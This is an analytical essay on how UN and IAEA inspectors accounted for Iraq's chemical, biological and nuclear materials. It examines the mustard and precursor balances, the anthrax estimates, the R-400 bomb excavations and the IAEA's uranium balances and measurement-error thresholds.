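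Shelf life is a weaker reason to drop an item altogether, because a missing weapon can be too old to be dangerous even if the government lied about it. UNSCOM wanted an answer on the shells partly because that would make it easier to accept Iraq's other unverified losses. An explanation of some missing sarin rockets could have helped in the same way, even if the sarin was useless. Tariq Aziz made the broader argument about shelf life in August 1998, when he complained to Butler that the inspectors ignored the decay of biological agents.

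Iraq changed its explanation for the shells. It first said it had lost them shortly after the Gulf War. In July 1998 it gave inspectors an oral report on its search for their remains, and the two sides agreed on further steps. UNSCOM's *Letter dated 20 November 1998 from the Executive Chairman* (1998) shows that the commission was still asking where Iraq had disposed of the shells and what had happened. Iraq later faced a public charge over the shells. A statement reproduced by the Acronym Institute asked for evidence "to credibly account for 550 mustard gas shells".

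In March 2003 an Iraqi commission inspecting depots told UNMOVIC that the discrepancy could have arisen because Iraq had used approximations in its December 2002 declaration. UNMOVIC said it would review the new accounting.

Iraq's figures make this explanation plausible. Iraq said it had filled 70,000 shells with chemical agents, mainly mustard, fired more than 54,000 of them and had 13,500 left before the Gulf War. These rounded figures leave up to 2,500 shells with no stated fate, and a 1 per cent error in the number fired would amount to about 540 shells. Inspectors also counted 208 fewer shells than the 13,000 Iraq declared as surviving the war.

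But the gap of 550 shells predated the 2002 declaration, and Iraq had previously described it as a loss. If the gap came only from rounding a number, there were no shells to lose. The new explanation may have been right, but it contradicted the earlier one, so UNMOVIC had good reason to ask for the underlying depot records.

### The mustard balance

Inspectors could also check the missing munitions against the agent that went into them. Mustard made up nearly three-quarters of the chemical agent Iraq declared it had produced.

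| Entry | Tonnes | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Produced | 2,850 | Iraqi declaration, with some records for 1987 and 1988 |
| Used, 1983 to 1988 | −2,070 | Iraqi declaration |
| Discarded during production | −100 | Iraqi declaration |
| Destroyed under supervision | −596 | Inspectors watched |
| Residual | 84 | |

UNMOVIC estimated that the missing munitions would hold up to about 80 tonnes of chemical agent. The 550 shells would hold a couple of tonnes, and some 450 missing aerial bombs would hold about 70.

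The match is even closer when the mustard loaded into munitions is counted separately. Iraq said it had loaded 2,443 tonnes. Subtracting the 2,070 tonnes it used and the 301 tonnes that inspectors saw destroyed in munitions leaves 72 tonnes, almost exactly what the missing shells and bombs would hold. The other 12 tonnes of the residual come from the 407 tonnes that Iraq never loaded, of which it discarded 100 and destroyed 295 under supervision.

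This agreement is weaker evidence than it appears. Inspectors had watched the disposal of only 21 per cent of the declared mustard. Wartime use was by far the largest deduction, and a 4 per cent error in that figure would either double the residual or eliminate it. If Iraq had estimated its wartime use by subtracting what was left from what it had made, the figures would have matched whether or not they were accurate.

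Most of the 84 tonnes also depended on how inspectors judged one piece of evidence. Iraq said that a fire in 1988 had destroyed 438 large mustard bombs. UNSCOM saw the remnants of several hundred, and in January 1999 it listed all 438 as accounted for. In 2003 UNMOVIC wrote that UNSCOM had been unable to verify the fire fully, and counted about 450 mustard bombs as missing. If UNMOVIC had kept UNSCOM's judgment, the missing munitions would have held only a few tonnes. As with the 14 missiles that Iraq said it had used as targets, UNMOVIC cited no new evidence that the fire had not destroyed the bombs.

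### More destroyed than should have existed

One chemical balance came out negative. By Iraq's figures, 477 tonnes of a precursor for the nerve agent tabun should have remained after the Gulf War, but Iraq destroyed 576 tonnes of it under UNSCOM supervision, 99 tonnes more than it should have had.

A negative residual means the records contain an error. Iraq cited incomplete records of what suppliers had delivered, what its plants had consumed, and what it had lost through leaks and poor storage. Losses cannot explain this case, because they would have left less of the chemical. Iraq must have either acquired more or used less than it declared.

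The surplus gives some idea of how large such errors could be. Iraq's figures implied a supply of 946 tonnes, of which it had used 469. An error of 99 tonnes is 10 per cent of that supply. A 10 per cent error in mustard production would be 285 tonnes, more than three times the residual. The mustard records may have been better than the precursor records, but a residual of 84 tonnes would mean much only if they were accurate to within 3 per cent, and inspectors had no good reason to assume that they were.

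The surplus was not entirely reassuring. If Iraq had received 99 tonnes more than it declared, it might also have received 200 tonnes more and kept the rest. UNMOVIC correctly wrote that it had no evidence that any of this precursor remained unaccounted for, but the declared total was unreliable and there was little else to rely on. UNSCOM could not verify the purchase of several thousand tonnes of precursors because suppliers had not sent the information it requested.

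A combined total can also understate the discrepancies in individual accounts. UNSCOM calculated that Iraq should have had 5,650 tonnes of key precursors left, but Iraq declared 3,915, a gap of 1,735 tonnes. One chemical alone was 1,772 tonnes short, but the total gap was smaller because surpluses of other chemicals partly offset the shortfalls. Iraq said that poor storage had ruined the missing chemical, and UNMOVIC found some support for this.

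The inspectors also made mistakes. UNSCOM recorded the destruction of 76 tonnes of bulk tabun and 40 of bulk sarin, while UNMOVIC gave these figures the other way round. The total is 116 tonnes either way, so a check of the total would miss the error. UNMOVIC also stated in its chapter on mustard that Iraq had declared 3,950 tonnes of chemical agents overall, but its figures for the individual agents add up to 3,859, the total UNSCOM had reported. The difference of 91 tonnes is probably a slip, but it is larger than the whole mustard residual.

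### The Air Force document

On 18 July 1998, in a safe at Iraqi Air Force headquarters, an inspector found a document that cast doubt on the starting total. It recorded how many special munitions the Air Force had used in the war with Iran. According to *UK Iraq strategy 1990 to 2000*, part of the report of Britain's Iraq Inquiry, Iraqi officials would not let the inspectors copy or remove it. The two sides agreed to seal it jointly and leave it with the Iraqi agency that dealt with inspections. Two weeks later Aziz told Butler that Iraq would never hand it over.

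In November Iraq argued that its actions in the 1980s were outside UNSCOM's mandate. This had some merit, because resolution 687 required Iraq to give up the weapons it still had, and a bomb dropped in 1986 no longer existed. UNSCOM replied that it could not establish what had remained in 1991 without knowing how many weapons Iraq had held in total and what it had done with them. UNSCOM's argument was stronger, because Iraq itself was citing wartime use to account for about 100,000 filled munitions and could not reasonably exclude the evidence for that use.

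Iraq finally gave the document to UNMOVIC on 30 November 2002, three days after inspections resumed, according to Dawn's *Excerpts from UN weapons report*. The document indicated that the Air Force had dropped about 13,000 chemical bombs between 1983 and 1988, while Iraq had declared 19,500. UNMOVIC put the exact difference at 6,526 bombs, which would have held about 1,000 tonnes of agent, mostly mustard.

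If the document was complete, the amount of chemical agent unaccounted for rose from about 80 tonnes to about 1,080. Iraq had declared that about 3,000 filled aerial bombs remained after the Gulf War, and another 6,526 would have more than tripled that stock.

None of these bombs would have appeared among the 127,941 munitions declared for January 1991. UNSCOM could have accounted for every declared munition and still missed all of these bombs. It recognised this in January 1999, when it wrote that the document "invalidates the starting point" of its accounting for the chemical weapons that remained in 1991.

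Blix told the Council on 27 January 2003 that UNMOVIC had to treat the bombs and their agent as "now unaccounted for" unless other evidence emerged. The wording was accurate but easy to mistake for a claim that Iraq had 1,000 tonnes of chemical agent. Iraq might instead have overstated how many bombs it had filled, or the document might have omitted some that Iraq had dropped.

Iraq said the document was incomplete. By its account, an Iraqi officer had compiled it in 1995 and had no figures for three airbases, because they had been occupied in 1991 and their records destroyed.

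This would explain the whole difference only if the three bases had dropped a third of all the chemical bombs Iraq declared it had used. Inspectors could have tested that against other evidence, such as the number of aircraft at each base or the missions they flew. The document was also a weak source in one respect, because the officer compiled it about seven years after the war with Iran ended.

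Iraq's explanation also left the source of its figure of 19,500 bombs unclear. If the records of the three bases no longer existed, the figure must have come from somewhere else. If Iraq had other records of the bombs' use, it could have shown them to the inspectors. If it had only subtracted the bombs it had left from the bombs it had filled, the figure was not independent evidence that it had dropped the rest.

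Records from the units that handled the bombs might have settled the matter, and Iraq's best defence against the Air Force document depended on that kind of information. UNMOVIC (2004) describes how chemical munitions went from the production site to depots and airbases, and then to artillery units and air force regiments. But Iraq had long refused to give details of the specific units, maintaining that the subject was outside the inspectors' mandate.

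UNMOVIC was still reviewing the explanation on 6 March 2003. It asked Iraq for the name and location of the officer who had compiled the document, and for all military organisations' complete records of the special munitions they had used. It thought usable mustard shells and bombs might remain in Iraq. The inspectors left twelve days later with the question still open. The Iraq Survey Group later judged that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical weapons in 1991.

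## The biological account: estimates where no balance could be drawn

UNSCOM could start from a declared total for chemical weapons and test parts of it, but it drew up no material balance for biological weapons. It did not trust Iraq's account of what it had made or of what had become of it, so it estimated how much Iraq could have produced. In March 2003, UNMOVIC argued that about 10,000 litres of anthrax, a bacterium whose spores can kill people who inhale them, might still exist.

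### Why UNSCOM rejected Iraq's figures

A biological balance starts with growth media, the nutrients in which bacteria multiply. Inspectors would compare the media Iraq acquired with the agent it made from them, and then compare that agent with what Iraq had put into weapons, wasted or destroyed.

The United Nations text of January 1999 gives Iraq's figures for both comparisons. Those for anthrax almost closed.

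| Entry | Litres | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Produced | 8,445 | A plant's annual report for 1990, with an estimate for earlier production |
| Put into weapons | −4,975 | The number of weapons multiplied by what each would hold |
| Wasted | −52.5 | Estimate |
| Destroyed in 1991 | −3,412 | Estimate, without records |
| Residual | 5.5 | |

The residual is less than 0.1 per cent of declared production, compared with 3 per cent in the mustard account. But UNSCOM called the quantities filled and destroyed "contrived estimates". Iraq's one good document was the annual report of its main biological plant, Al Hakam, and it covered only 1990. Iraq may have used subtraction to calculate the amount destroyed, as with wartime use in the mustard account, so the near-zero residual proves little.

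UNSCOM found the same problem in the account of growth media. Iraq had calculated its media use from the amount of agent it said it had produced. It also reported that media had been stolen from a school where it had moved equipment and supplies during the Gulf War. UNSCOM had reason to believe that Iraq had never stored any media there, and thought Iraq had calculated the loss to bring the balance to zero.

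Iraq also adjusted its account to fit laboratory results. It had declared that it filled five missile warheads with anthrax and 16 with botulinum toxin. After tests found traces of anthrax on at least seven warheads, an Iraqi official suggested in July 1998 that the correct figures were 16 with anthrax and five with botulinum toxin. Iraq then suggested that it had filled fewer bombs with anthrax than it had declared, and insisted that the total quantity of agent had not changed. Amer Rashid, an Iraqi minister, said the new warhead figures came from mathematical reasoning and the test results. Because Iraq had fitted its declaration to the inspectors' evidence, that evidence could no longer provide an independent check on the declaration.

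UNSCOM had some confidence that Iraq had put anthrax and botulinum toxin into weapons, because it had found traces of both, but it had "little or no confidence" in the quantities Iraq said it had produced, filled or destroyed.

UNSCOM relied on indirect evidence in place of a balance, as it had done successfully before. In April 1995 it told the Security Council that Iraq had not accounted for materials it might have used in a biological programme. Iraq had imported far more growth media than its small civilian industry could use, and UNSCOM saw a high risk that it had bought the media to make weapons. Iraq admitted the programme that July. But UNSCOM had needed this evidence only to show that a programme existed, and could not use it to work out how much agent Iraq had made or how much was left.

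UNSCOM also asked about military planning. Knowing how much agent the armed forces wanted would have helped it judge whether the declared amounts were plausible. Iraq said it had drawn up no plans for large-scale production. Only about 200 of the documents from Hussein Kamal's farm concerned the biological programme, and most of those dealt with research.

In July 1998 Iraq pressed visiting experts for a quicker way to settle the biological account, a "quality assessment" of whether any biological weapons or agents remained in Iraq. UNSCOM replied that nobody could judge the quality of an agent without knowing how Iraq had stored it, and that resolution 687 required Iraq to give up its biological weapons whatever their quality.

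### How much Iraq could have made

Iraq declared that it had produced 8,445 litres of anthrax. UNSCOM estimated that Iraq could have made about 22,000 to 39,000 litres with the equipment available to the programme, and about 15,000 to 25,000 litres with the growth media that UNSCOM could not account for. UNMOVIC repeated both estimates in March 2003. The lowest figure is nearly twice the declared amount, and the highest is more than four and a half times as much.

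In January 1999 UNSCOM had published a single estimate of 26,000 litres, based on the minimum quantity of missing growth media. It thought the amount missing was probably much higher. UNMOVIC did not explain why the range it attributed to UNSCOM stopped below 26,000 litres, or make clear whether that range included the declared 8,445 litres or was in addition to them.

All these figures are ceilings, meaning the most that Iraq could have made, so they can include things Iraq never made. A residual, by contrast, starts from things a country has acquired or admits to having made, so everything in it existed at some time unless the account contains an error.

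Suppose a bakery has ovens that could bake 1,000 loaves a day, and it reports baking 300. An inspector who doubts the report knows that the bakery cannot have hidden more than 700 loaves that day. But the inspector has no reason to think that it hid 700, because the ovens may have stood cold or baked something else. For a weapons programme, the rule is:

hidden stock ≤ production capacity − accepted use, losses and destruction

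UNSCOM had not accepted any of the quantities that Iraq subtracted from its anthrax production, so the hidden stock could have been anywhere from zero to 39,000 litres under the equipment estimate.

Iraq had also used the same equipment for more than one agent, so time spent on botulinum toxin was not available for anthrax. UNMOVIC thought that any botulinum toxin left from 1991 would have lost its potency, but it still wanted to know how much Iraq had made, partly because that affected how much anthrax Iraq could have made. UNSCOM also did not know whether Iraq had kept the missing growth media or used them to make more agent.

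The ceilings gave inspectors a reason to doubt Iraq's declaration. Iraq said it had left equipment idle for long periods, including some after August 1990, when Hussein Kamal had reportedly ordered maximum production. UNSCOM found Iraq's explanations for the idle periods technically implausible and had evidence that spare parts Iraq said it lacked were available. Inspectors could reasonably suspect that Iraq had made more than it declared, but they could not tell from the ceilings how much more.

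### The inference to 10,000 litres

UNMOVIC tried to answer that question in its document of 6 March 2003. It reasoned from how much agent Iraq had at the start of the Gulf War to where Iraq had stored it, and from there to whether Iraq had destroyed it. The table lists the steps and the basis for each.

| Step | Support | Type of support |
|---|---|---|
| Iraq made 8,425 litres of anthrax in 1990 | Al Hakam's annual report | Document |
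| It had 7,000 litres more biological agent than it declared | "Credible information" that UNMOVIC did not describe | Undisclosed information |
| The extra agent was most likely all anthrax | The priority Iraq gave to anthrax, and its plans for spray tanks | Plausibility |
| Iraq made it in early January 1991 | Traces of anthrax at a second plant, a scientist's testimony and a capacity estimate | Physical evidence, testimony and plausibility |
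| Iraq moved its bulk agent away from Al Hakam before the war | A general evacuation order that Iraq had described, and more "credible information" | Iraqi statement, undisclosed information and plausibility |
| Iraq did not destroy the agent at Al Hakam in July and August 1991 | The risk that inspectors would discover it | Plausibility |
| About 10,000 litres was not destroyed and might still exist | All the earlier steps | Inference |

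Iraq said it had about 3,400 litres of anthrax left after filling its weapons, and another 7,000 would bring the total to 10,400. This is consistent with UNMOVIC's separate estimate that Iraq had stored about 21,000 litres of biological agents away from Al Hakam, about half of it anthrax.

But both the 7,000 and the 21,000 depend on information that UNMOVIC did not publish. It said only that it had been obliged to omit some sensitive material. It may have had good reason, such as protecting a source, but Iraq could not answer evidence it had not seen, and readers of the document could not judge how reliable the evidence was.

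Part of the case that Iraq produced anthrax at a vaccine plant in January 1991 was strong. UNSCOM had found anthrax on equipment at the plant, where Iraq said it had made none, and the strain was consistent with the one in the weapons programme. Al Hakam's report for 1990 indicated no anthrax production at the vaccine plant that year. UNMOVIC trusted the report, so it dated production to the following January. One senior scientist said the plant's equipment had been running then, but could not say what it was making.

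UNMOVIC also calculated that the vaccine plant and Al Hakam together could have made about 7,000 litres of anthrax in the first two weeks of 1991, and noted that this closely matched the extra quantity suggested by its other information. But this figure is another upper limit, so the match would be significant only if both plants had worked at capacity for the whole fortnight and made nothing but anthrax. UNMOVIC thought it likely that Al Hakam was running because Iraq wanted more anthrax, though it cited no direct evidence of this.

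The evidence of that demand was Iraq's plan to turn 12 aircraft fuel tanks into spray tanks, which together would have needed over 24,000 litres of agent. The plan gave Iraq a motive to produce more agent, but Iraq had completed only four tanks by the end of the war. Even with the extra 7,000 litres, it would have had less than half the anthrax needed for all 12.

UNMOVIC's argument that Iraq moved the agent is easier to accept. Iraq said it had ordered its weapons plants to evacuate dangerous materials and essential assets by 15 January 1991, and that it had removed equipment and growth media from Al Hakam. Leaving the agent behind would have been odd, since it was the most valuable thing there and bombing could have spread it over a wide area.

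UNMOVIC then argued that Iraq would not have brought the agent back that summer, because inspectors were already in the country and Iraq was removing signs of the weapons programme from Al Hakam. It concluded that the declared destruction there very probably "did not occur".

The physical evidence was less clear. In 1996 UNSCOM found live anthrax spores at the Al Hakam dump where Iraq said it had destroyed its bulk agent. UNSCOM doubted that the spores came from the declared destruction, because the treatment Iraq described should have killed them. Iraq also suggested that they came from production waste dumped in earlier years.

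UNMOVIC's *Fifteenth quarterly report on the activities of the United Nations Monitoring, Verification* (2003), published in November, added a genetic analysis showing that the spores at the dump belonged to the strain Iraq said it had used for weapons. UNMOVIC wrote that Iraq's statements were consistent with test results indicating that it had destroyed some of its biological weapons and agents at the declared locations. This judgement was milder than the one in March, but the genetic match could not distinguish destroyed stock from production waste or establish a quantity.

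The last step is the weakest, because even if Iraq did not destroy the anthrax at Al Hakam in July and August 1991, it could have destroyed it somewhere else or at another time. UNMOVIC recognised this when it asked Iraq for proof in case the destruction had taken place later than declared, but it still called its conclusion a "strong presumption".

A conclusion can be unlikely even when each step towards it is likely. For the full 10,000 litres to have survived, five things had to be true: Iraq had the extra agent, the agent was anthrax, Iraq moved its stock, it did not destroy that stock at Al Hakam, and it did not destroy it anywhere else. If each has an 80 per cent chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all five are true is 0.8⁵, or about 33 per cent. At 95 per cent each, it is about 77 per cent. The undisclosed information may have made some of the steps almost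 certain, but readers of the published document could not tell.

UNMOVIC had been more cautious a few weeks earlier. On 27 January Blix told the Security Council that there were "strong indications" that Iraq had made more anthrax than it had declared and had kept at least some of it past the declared destruction date. He said, without giving a quantity, that "it might still exist", according to the excerpts in Dawn.

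UNMOVIC made its usual request for any remaining stock or evidence of destruction. It also wanted credible evidence to explain the traces at the vaccine plant and the missing media, and to support Iraq's statements that it had made no anthrax in 1991 and had not moved its bulk agent. Iraq might have found a supplier's invoice or a record of spoiled media. But to show that it had made no anthrax in January 1991, it would have needed operating records for a period when it said it had produced nothing.

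### The R-400 bombs

Iraq said it had put more than half its anthrax into 50 aerial bombs and five missile warheads, so the anthrax account depended partly on a count of weapons. The bombs were R-400s, which Iraq developed in 1990 to deliver chemical agents from low-flying aircraft. It later adapted some for biological agents. Most of the adapted bombs had a black stripe on the casing and a coating inside.

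Iraq declared in 1992 that it had made 1,200 R-400 bombs, and raised the figure to 1,550 after admitting its biological programme in 1995. It first said it had filled 166 of them with biological agents. It then produced an extract from a diary recording the destruction of 157 R-400s, and reduced its declaration to match. It changed only the number filled with aflatoxin, a fungal poison, from 16 to 7. The declaration still listed 100 bombs with botulinum toxin and 50 with anthrax, though Iraq acknowledged that the figures for each agent were guesses. UNSCOM pointed out that the diary did not make clear whether the 157 bombs had contained biological agents.

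Iraq said it had destroyed all 157 bombs at the Al Azzizziyah firing range in July 1991. In 1997 UNSCOM dug up three intact bombs and fragments of about 20 others there, but stopped because of the risk from unexploded munitions. Iraq resumed the dig in February 2003, with UNMOVIC watching. By 3 March it had recovered eight complete bombs, 94 base plates and over 250 fragments. Some fragments had the black stripe or traces of the coating.

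The dig was still going on ten days later, according to the IAEA (2003). The Arms Control Association's *Inspectors' Accomplishments in Iraq, 2002-2003* gives the final count from UNMOVIC's May 2003 report. Iraq had excavated 104 bombs and UNSCOM had found 24 earlier, bringing the total to 128 of the 157. Liquid from two of the bombs contained anthrax DNA.

This was good evidence that Iraq had destroyed many R-400s at the range and that some had contained anthrax. But UNMOVIC had warned on 6 March that the dig was unlikely to settle the issue, for two reasons. First, biological and chemical R-400s had base plates that looked the same, and the imported conventional bomb on which Iraq had modelled the R-400 possibly did too. Even finding 157 base plates would therefore not have proved that Iraq had destroyed 157 biological bombs.

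The second reason was that nobody had verified how many R-400 bombs Iraq had made for biological use. Iraq said it had ordered 200, but UNMOVIC thought there might have been other orders, which a full count of the declared bombs would not reveal.

Other evidence also directly contradicted Iraq's account. Photographs showed biological R-400s at the Al Walid airbase in October 1991, although Iraq said it had destroyed them all by August and had never deployed any there. The dig's findings could not explain the photographs. UNSCOM had also found botulinum toxin in a bomb of the ordinary type, which Iraq said it had never filled with that agent, so inspectors could not rely on the markings to identify every biological bomb.

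The inspectors' totals were inconsistent too. In January 1999 UNSCOM wrote that it could not account for about 500 of the R-400s Iraq had destroyed on its own, and the Amorim panel's report to the UN Security Council repeated that figure. UNMOVIC wrote in 2003 that UNSCOM had left at least 300 to 350 unaccounted for. Neither body explained the difference, but UNSCOM's table of munitions suggests a possible source.

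| Bombs treated as unaccounted for | Number |
|---|---|
| The empty bombs that Iraq said it had melted | 308 |
| The melted bombs, plus the biological bombs for which UNSCOM had no remains (157 − 60) | 405 |
| The melted bombs, plus all 157 biological bombs | 465 |
| The melted bombs, plus the biological bombs still missing after the dig of 2003 (157 − 128) | 337 |

UNMOVIC may have counted little more than the melted bombs, while UNSCOM may have included all 157 biological bombs and rounded up. This only partly reconciles the two counts. UNSCOM said it could not account for the 500 bombs because of "the state and extent of their destruction", which sounds more like bombs Iraq had blown up. UNSCOM may have meant mainly the 527 chemical bombs Iraq said it had destroyed, although UNSCOM had seen remnants consistent with that number.

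The 60 in the table is uncertain. According to its chemical annex, UNSCOM found the remains of up to 60 biological R-400s, but its biological annex describes at most 48. The final count of 128 includes only 24 from UNSCOM's work. If UNSCOM had found 60, and Iraq had dug up none of the same bombs again, the total would be 164, seven more than Iraq said it had destroyed.

Even on the lower count, Iraq had shown remains of 82 per cent of the declared biological bombs. UNMOVIC had no rule for deciding whether 82 per cent was enough, or how much weight to give a good count of destroyed bombs when the number produced was unknown. At the end of May it reported that neither the inspections nor Iraq's declarations had shortened the list of unaccounted-for items, according to a UN summary that ScienceBlog reproduced. Dawn reported on 2 June that the anthrax was still on the list, but UNMOVIC did not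 join the United States and Britain in concluding that Iraq had hidden stockpiles.

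## The nuclear account: judged by a coherent picture instead of a full count

The IAEA's account of Iraq's nuclear programme had gaps too, including nearly three tonnes of uranium that inspectors could not find. But by early 1999 the IAEA was satisfied that it had a "technically coherent picture" of the programme. It saw no sign that Iraq still had nuclear weapons, meaningful amounts of material for making them, or the plants to produce that material. The IAEA gave its fullest explanation in a report that the UN Secretary-General forwarded to the Security Council for the Amorim panel to use (Annan 1999, *Lettre datée du 8 février 1999*). The IAEA still had questions for Iraq, but it thought inspectors could carry out full monitoring without the answers.

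### Nearly three tonnes of missing uranium

A nuclear weapon needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium. Only 0.7 per cent of natural uranium is the isotope uranium-235, and an enrichment plant has to raise that share. Iraq was aiming for 93 per cent.

Much of the uranium account was easy to close. The IAEA's October 1997 report, published as the UN Security Council's *Note du Secrétaire général* (1997), describes 563 tonnes of uranium concentrate that Iraq had bought from Portugal and Niger. It came in 1,774 barrels, and the packing lists gave each barrel's weight and batch number. Inspectors weighed and sampled the barrels and found all but about 40 kilograms, which was lost from a barrel damaged in 1991 while Iraq was hiding and recovering material.

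Iraq had never reported its uranium dioxide from Brazil and had no shipping documents for it. It told inspectors that it had received about 27 tonnes and used 4.4, but the remaining stock was much smaller than those figures implied. In July 1994 Brazil confirmed from its records that it had sent 24.3 tonnes. Inspectors could then work out from the remaining stock that Iraq had used 3.6 tonnes. The apparent shortage came from errors in Iraq's declaration.

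The IAEA also faced the problem that inspectors had been unable to resolve in the anthrax account, a plant that could have made far more than Iraq declared. The Al-Qaim plant was designed to extract 103 tonnes of uranium a year from phosphoric acid, or about 600 tonnes over six years, but Iraq declared 109 tonnes.

This time inspectors had daily production reports for 1986 to 1990, and they sampled the ore to estimate how much uranium the acid had contained. The acid held about 60 per cent of the uranium the designers had expected, and it flowed at about half the planned rate. The plant recovered 78 per cent of the uranium instead of 93, and it ran for 214 days a year instead of 317. Together, these shortfalls give:

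0.60 × 0.50 × (78 ÷ 93) × (214 ÷ 317) ≈ 0.17

That is about 105 tonnes over six years, close to what Iraq declared.

The missing uranium came from two sites that processed it further.

| Site | Uranium received (kg) | Found, or estimated in waste and other losses (kg) | Difference (kg) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Al Jesira | 98,512 | 96,747 | 1,765 |
| Tuwaitha | 14,789 | 13,703 | 1,086 |
| Total difference | | | 2,851 |

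Iraq had moved material to hide it, bombing had scattered some, and Iraq had dissolved its uranium castings in acid to remove the traces. The IAEA found the differences plausible, although it could not rule out that Iraq had salvaged and hidden some of the uranium. At Tuwaitha the difference was 7 per cent of what the site had received, more than double the 3 per cent missing from the mustard account. Yet it never became a disarmament issue, because natural uranium needs much more processing before it can be used in a weapon.

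### Measurement error and the significant quantity

The IAEA has a numerical way of judging such gaps, which it uses in ordinary inspections of civilian nuclear plants. For each plant and period, inspectors calculate a residual, which they call material unaccounted for (MUF):

MUF = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

Material unaccounted for (MUF) is rarely zero, because instruments are imprecise and material sticks in pipes. The standard safeguards agreement therefore requires the IAEA to state both the figure and its accuracy. Inspectors can then compare both with a "significant quantity", roughly the amount from which a country might be able to make one nuclear explosive. The IAEA sets this at 8 kilograms of plutonium, 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, or 10 tonnes of natural uranium.

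Iraq's missing uranium was less than 30 per cent of a significant quantity. It contained about 20 kilograms of uranium-235, and Iraq would have had to enrich the uranium before using it in a weapon. The IAEA reasoned similarly after looters reached the uranium store near Tuwaitha in 2003. Inspectors estimated that at least 10 kilograms of uranium compounds could have been dispersed. According to Nuclear Engineering International, the IAEA's director general, Mohamed ElBaradei, said the type and quantity were "not sensitive from a proliferation point of view". He still asked the occupation authorities to recover the material.

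Measurement accuracy matters as much as the amount of material unaccounted for (MUF). If measurement errors follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and inspectors accept a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm, they should raise the alarm when MUF exceeds 1.65σ. At that threshold, a loss must be at least 3.3σ for inspectors to have a 95 per cent chance of detecting it. The table applies this to two invented plants.

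| | Plant handling natural uranium | Plant handling plutonium |
|---|---|---|
| Material handled in a year | 100 tonnes | 8 tonnes |
| MUF | 300 kg | 0 kg |
| Measurement error (σ) | 200 kg | 80 kg |
| Loss that inspectors would detect 95 per cent of the time | 660 kg | 264 kg |
| Significant quantity | 10,000 kg | 8 kg |

The uranium plant has 300 kilograms unaccounted for, but inspectors can accept this because it is within the normal range of error and far below a significant quantity. The plutonium plant has a perfect balance, yet someone could have taken several significant quantities without the measurements revealing it, so inspectors there also need seals, cameras and other checks.

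Even an exact count covers only the material inspectors know about. On 19 and 20 November 1990, the IAEA verified Iraq's stock of research reactor fuel. Iraq was secretly planning to divert that fuel to a weapon and was enriching uranium at Al Tarmiya, an undeclared plant.

### From a coherent picture to monitoring

After 1991 the IAEA therefore tried to understand the whole programme. It never set out its closure criterion as a formal rule, but its reports follow a consistent line of reasoning:

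1. Inspectors reconstructed each stage of the programme, from buying uranium to designing the weapon.
2. They compared the result with Iraq's declaration and found no significant discrepancies.
3. They confirmed that Iraq's known weapon-usable material had left the country and that the known plants for producing more no longer existed.
4. They searched other sites for anything that did not fit the picture.
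5. They considered whether the remaining gaps would prevent them from monitoring Iraq effectively.
6. Where they lacked an answer, they planned the monitoring on a cautious assumption about what Iraq could do.

Captured documents made the first step much easier. In September and October 1991, inspectors obtained a large cache of documents on Petrochemical Project 3, the code name for much of the programme. The IAEA called them "of immense assistance", in a passage that the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) reproduces. Iraq took most of them back for about six hours and removed some, but the rest still gave inspectors a record that Iraq had not written for them. UNSCOM had nothing comparable for the biological programme.

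The fifth step was the biggest reason the nuclear account differed from the others. The next table shows how the IAEA treated the open nuclear questions in February 1999.

| What was missing | Iraq's explanation | How the IAEA dealt with it |
|---|---|---|
| Drawings of the weapon and its main parts | Work had not reached the stage that needed detailed drawings | Assumed that Iraq could build an implosion weapon, in which explosives compress the core |
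| Most of the foreign drawings of centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium by spinning it as a gas | Iraq could not supply further documents | Accepted that Iraq had already tested a working centrifuge, so the drawings would change little |
| The identity of a foreigner who offered help in about October 1990 | Iraq had not taken up the offer, for fear of exposing the programme | Had no evidence to the contrary, but kept asking |
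| A government decision to abandon the programme | No such document existed | Accepted that other orders, including one dissolving the main project in early 1992, tended to support Iraq |

The cautious assumptions were the criterion's main safeguard. In its monitoring, the IAEA assumed that Iraq could turn any suitable material or technology it obtained into a weapon, as the Amorim panel's later proposal also did. The IAEA also assumed that Iraq had kept documents, samples of important components and perhaps some natural uranium. It said these assumptions came from logical reasoning, not concrete evidence. Iraq gained nothing by withholding a drawing, because the inspectors already planned as though Iraq had it.

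The IAEA assumed that Iraq had kept a weapon design, so it only had to watch for the material and plants that the design would require. But if UNMOVIC had assumed that Iraq still had anthrax, its monitors would have had to find the anthrax itself.

Unlike UNSCOM's list, the IAEA's got shorter. In October 1997 it had five unresolved matters. One was a summary of the programme's achievements, which Iraq was reluctant to write because it feared provoking more questions. It offered to supply one after "the nuclear file is closed". According to the IAEA's *The Implementation of United Nations Security Council Resolutions Relating to Iraq* (1998), Iraq delivered a draft in February 1998 and an acceptable version in April. Iraq also described its post-war purchasing system. By October 1998 the IAEA had regrouped what was left under three headings: missing documents, outside help and proof of abandonment.

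### Why nuclear weapons suited this approach

The criterion depended on Iraq needing many kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium to build a nuclear weapon, however good its design. Iraq's only substantial stock was its reactor fuel, which contained almost 50 kilograms of highly enriched uranium. Inspectors could count and measure the fuel, and the last of it left Iraq in February 1994. Iraq's own plants had produced no more than a few grams of weapon-usable material.

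Making more weapons-usable nuclear material would have required facilities that are hard to hide from inspectors who can go anywhere. Iraq had planned two industrial plants, each with 90 electromagnetic separators to produce 15 kilograms of highly enriched uranium a year. After 1991 the IAEA sampled Iraq's rivers and lakes for traces of nuclear work, using methods sensitive enough to pick up radioisotopes from hospitals. By August 1998 its monitoring group had carried out almost 1,500 inspections, most of them without notice. The group needed no more than eight technicians permanently in Iraq. The IAEA estimated the direct cost of full monitoring at about $10 million a year, although it relied on UNSCOM for transport and other support.

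In Iraq, removing the material mattered more than knowing its exact quantity. For Iran, PBS's *UN watchdog hasn't been able to verify Iran's stockpile*, an Associated Press story of November 2025, gives the IAEA's last figure as 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched up to 60 per cent, which would contain about ten significant quantities. That figure was precise, but inspectors had been without access to the material for five months.

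The one serious gap was that Iraq might have got around the bottleneck by buying weapon-usable material abroad. The IAEA acknowledged that this would be a severe challenge for its monitors. *Letter dated 3 December 1997 from the Secretary-General* (Annan, 1997) passed to the Council a November 1997 briefing in which the agency called it "essential to resolve all matters" of possible outside help.

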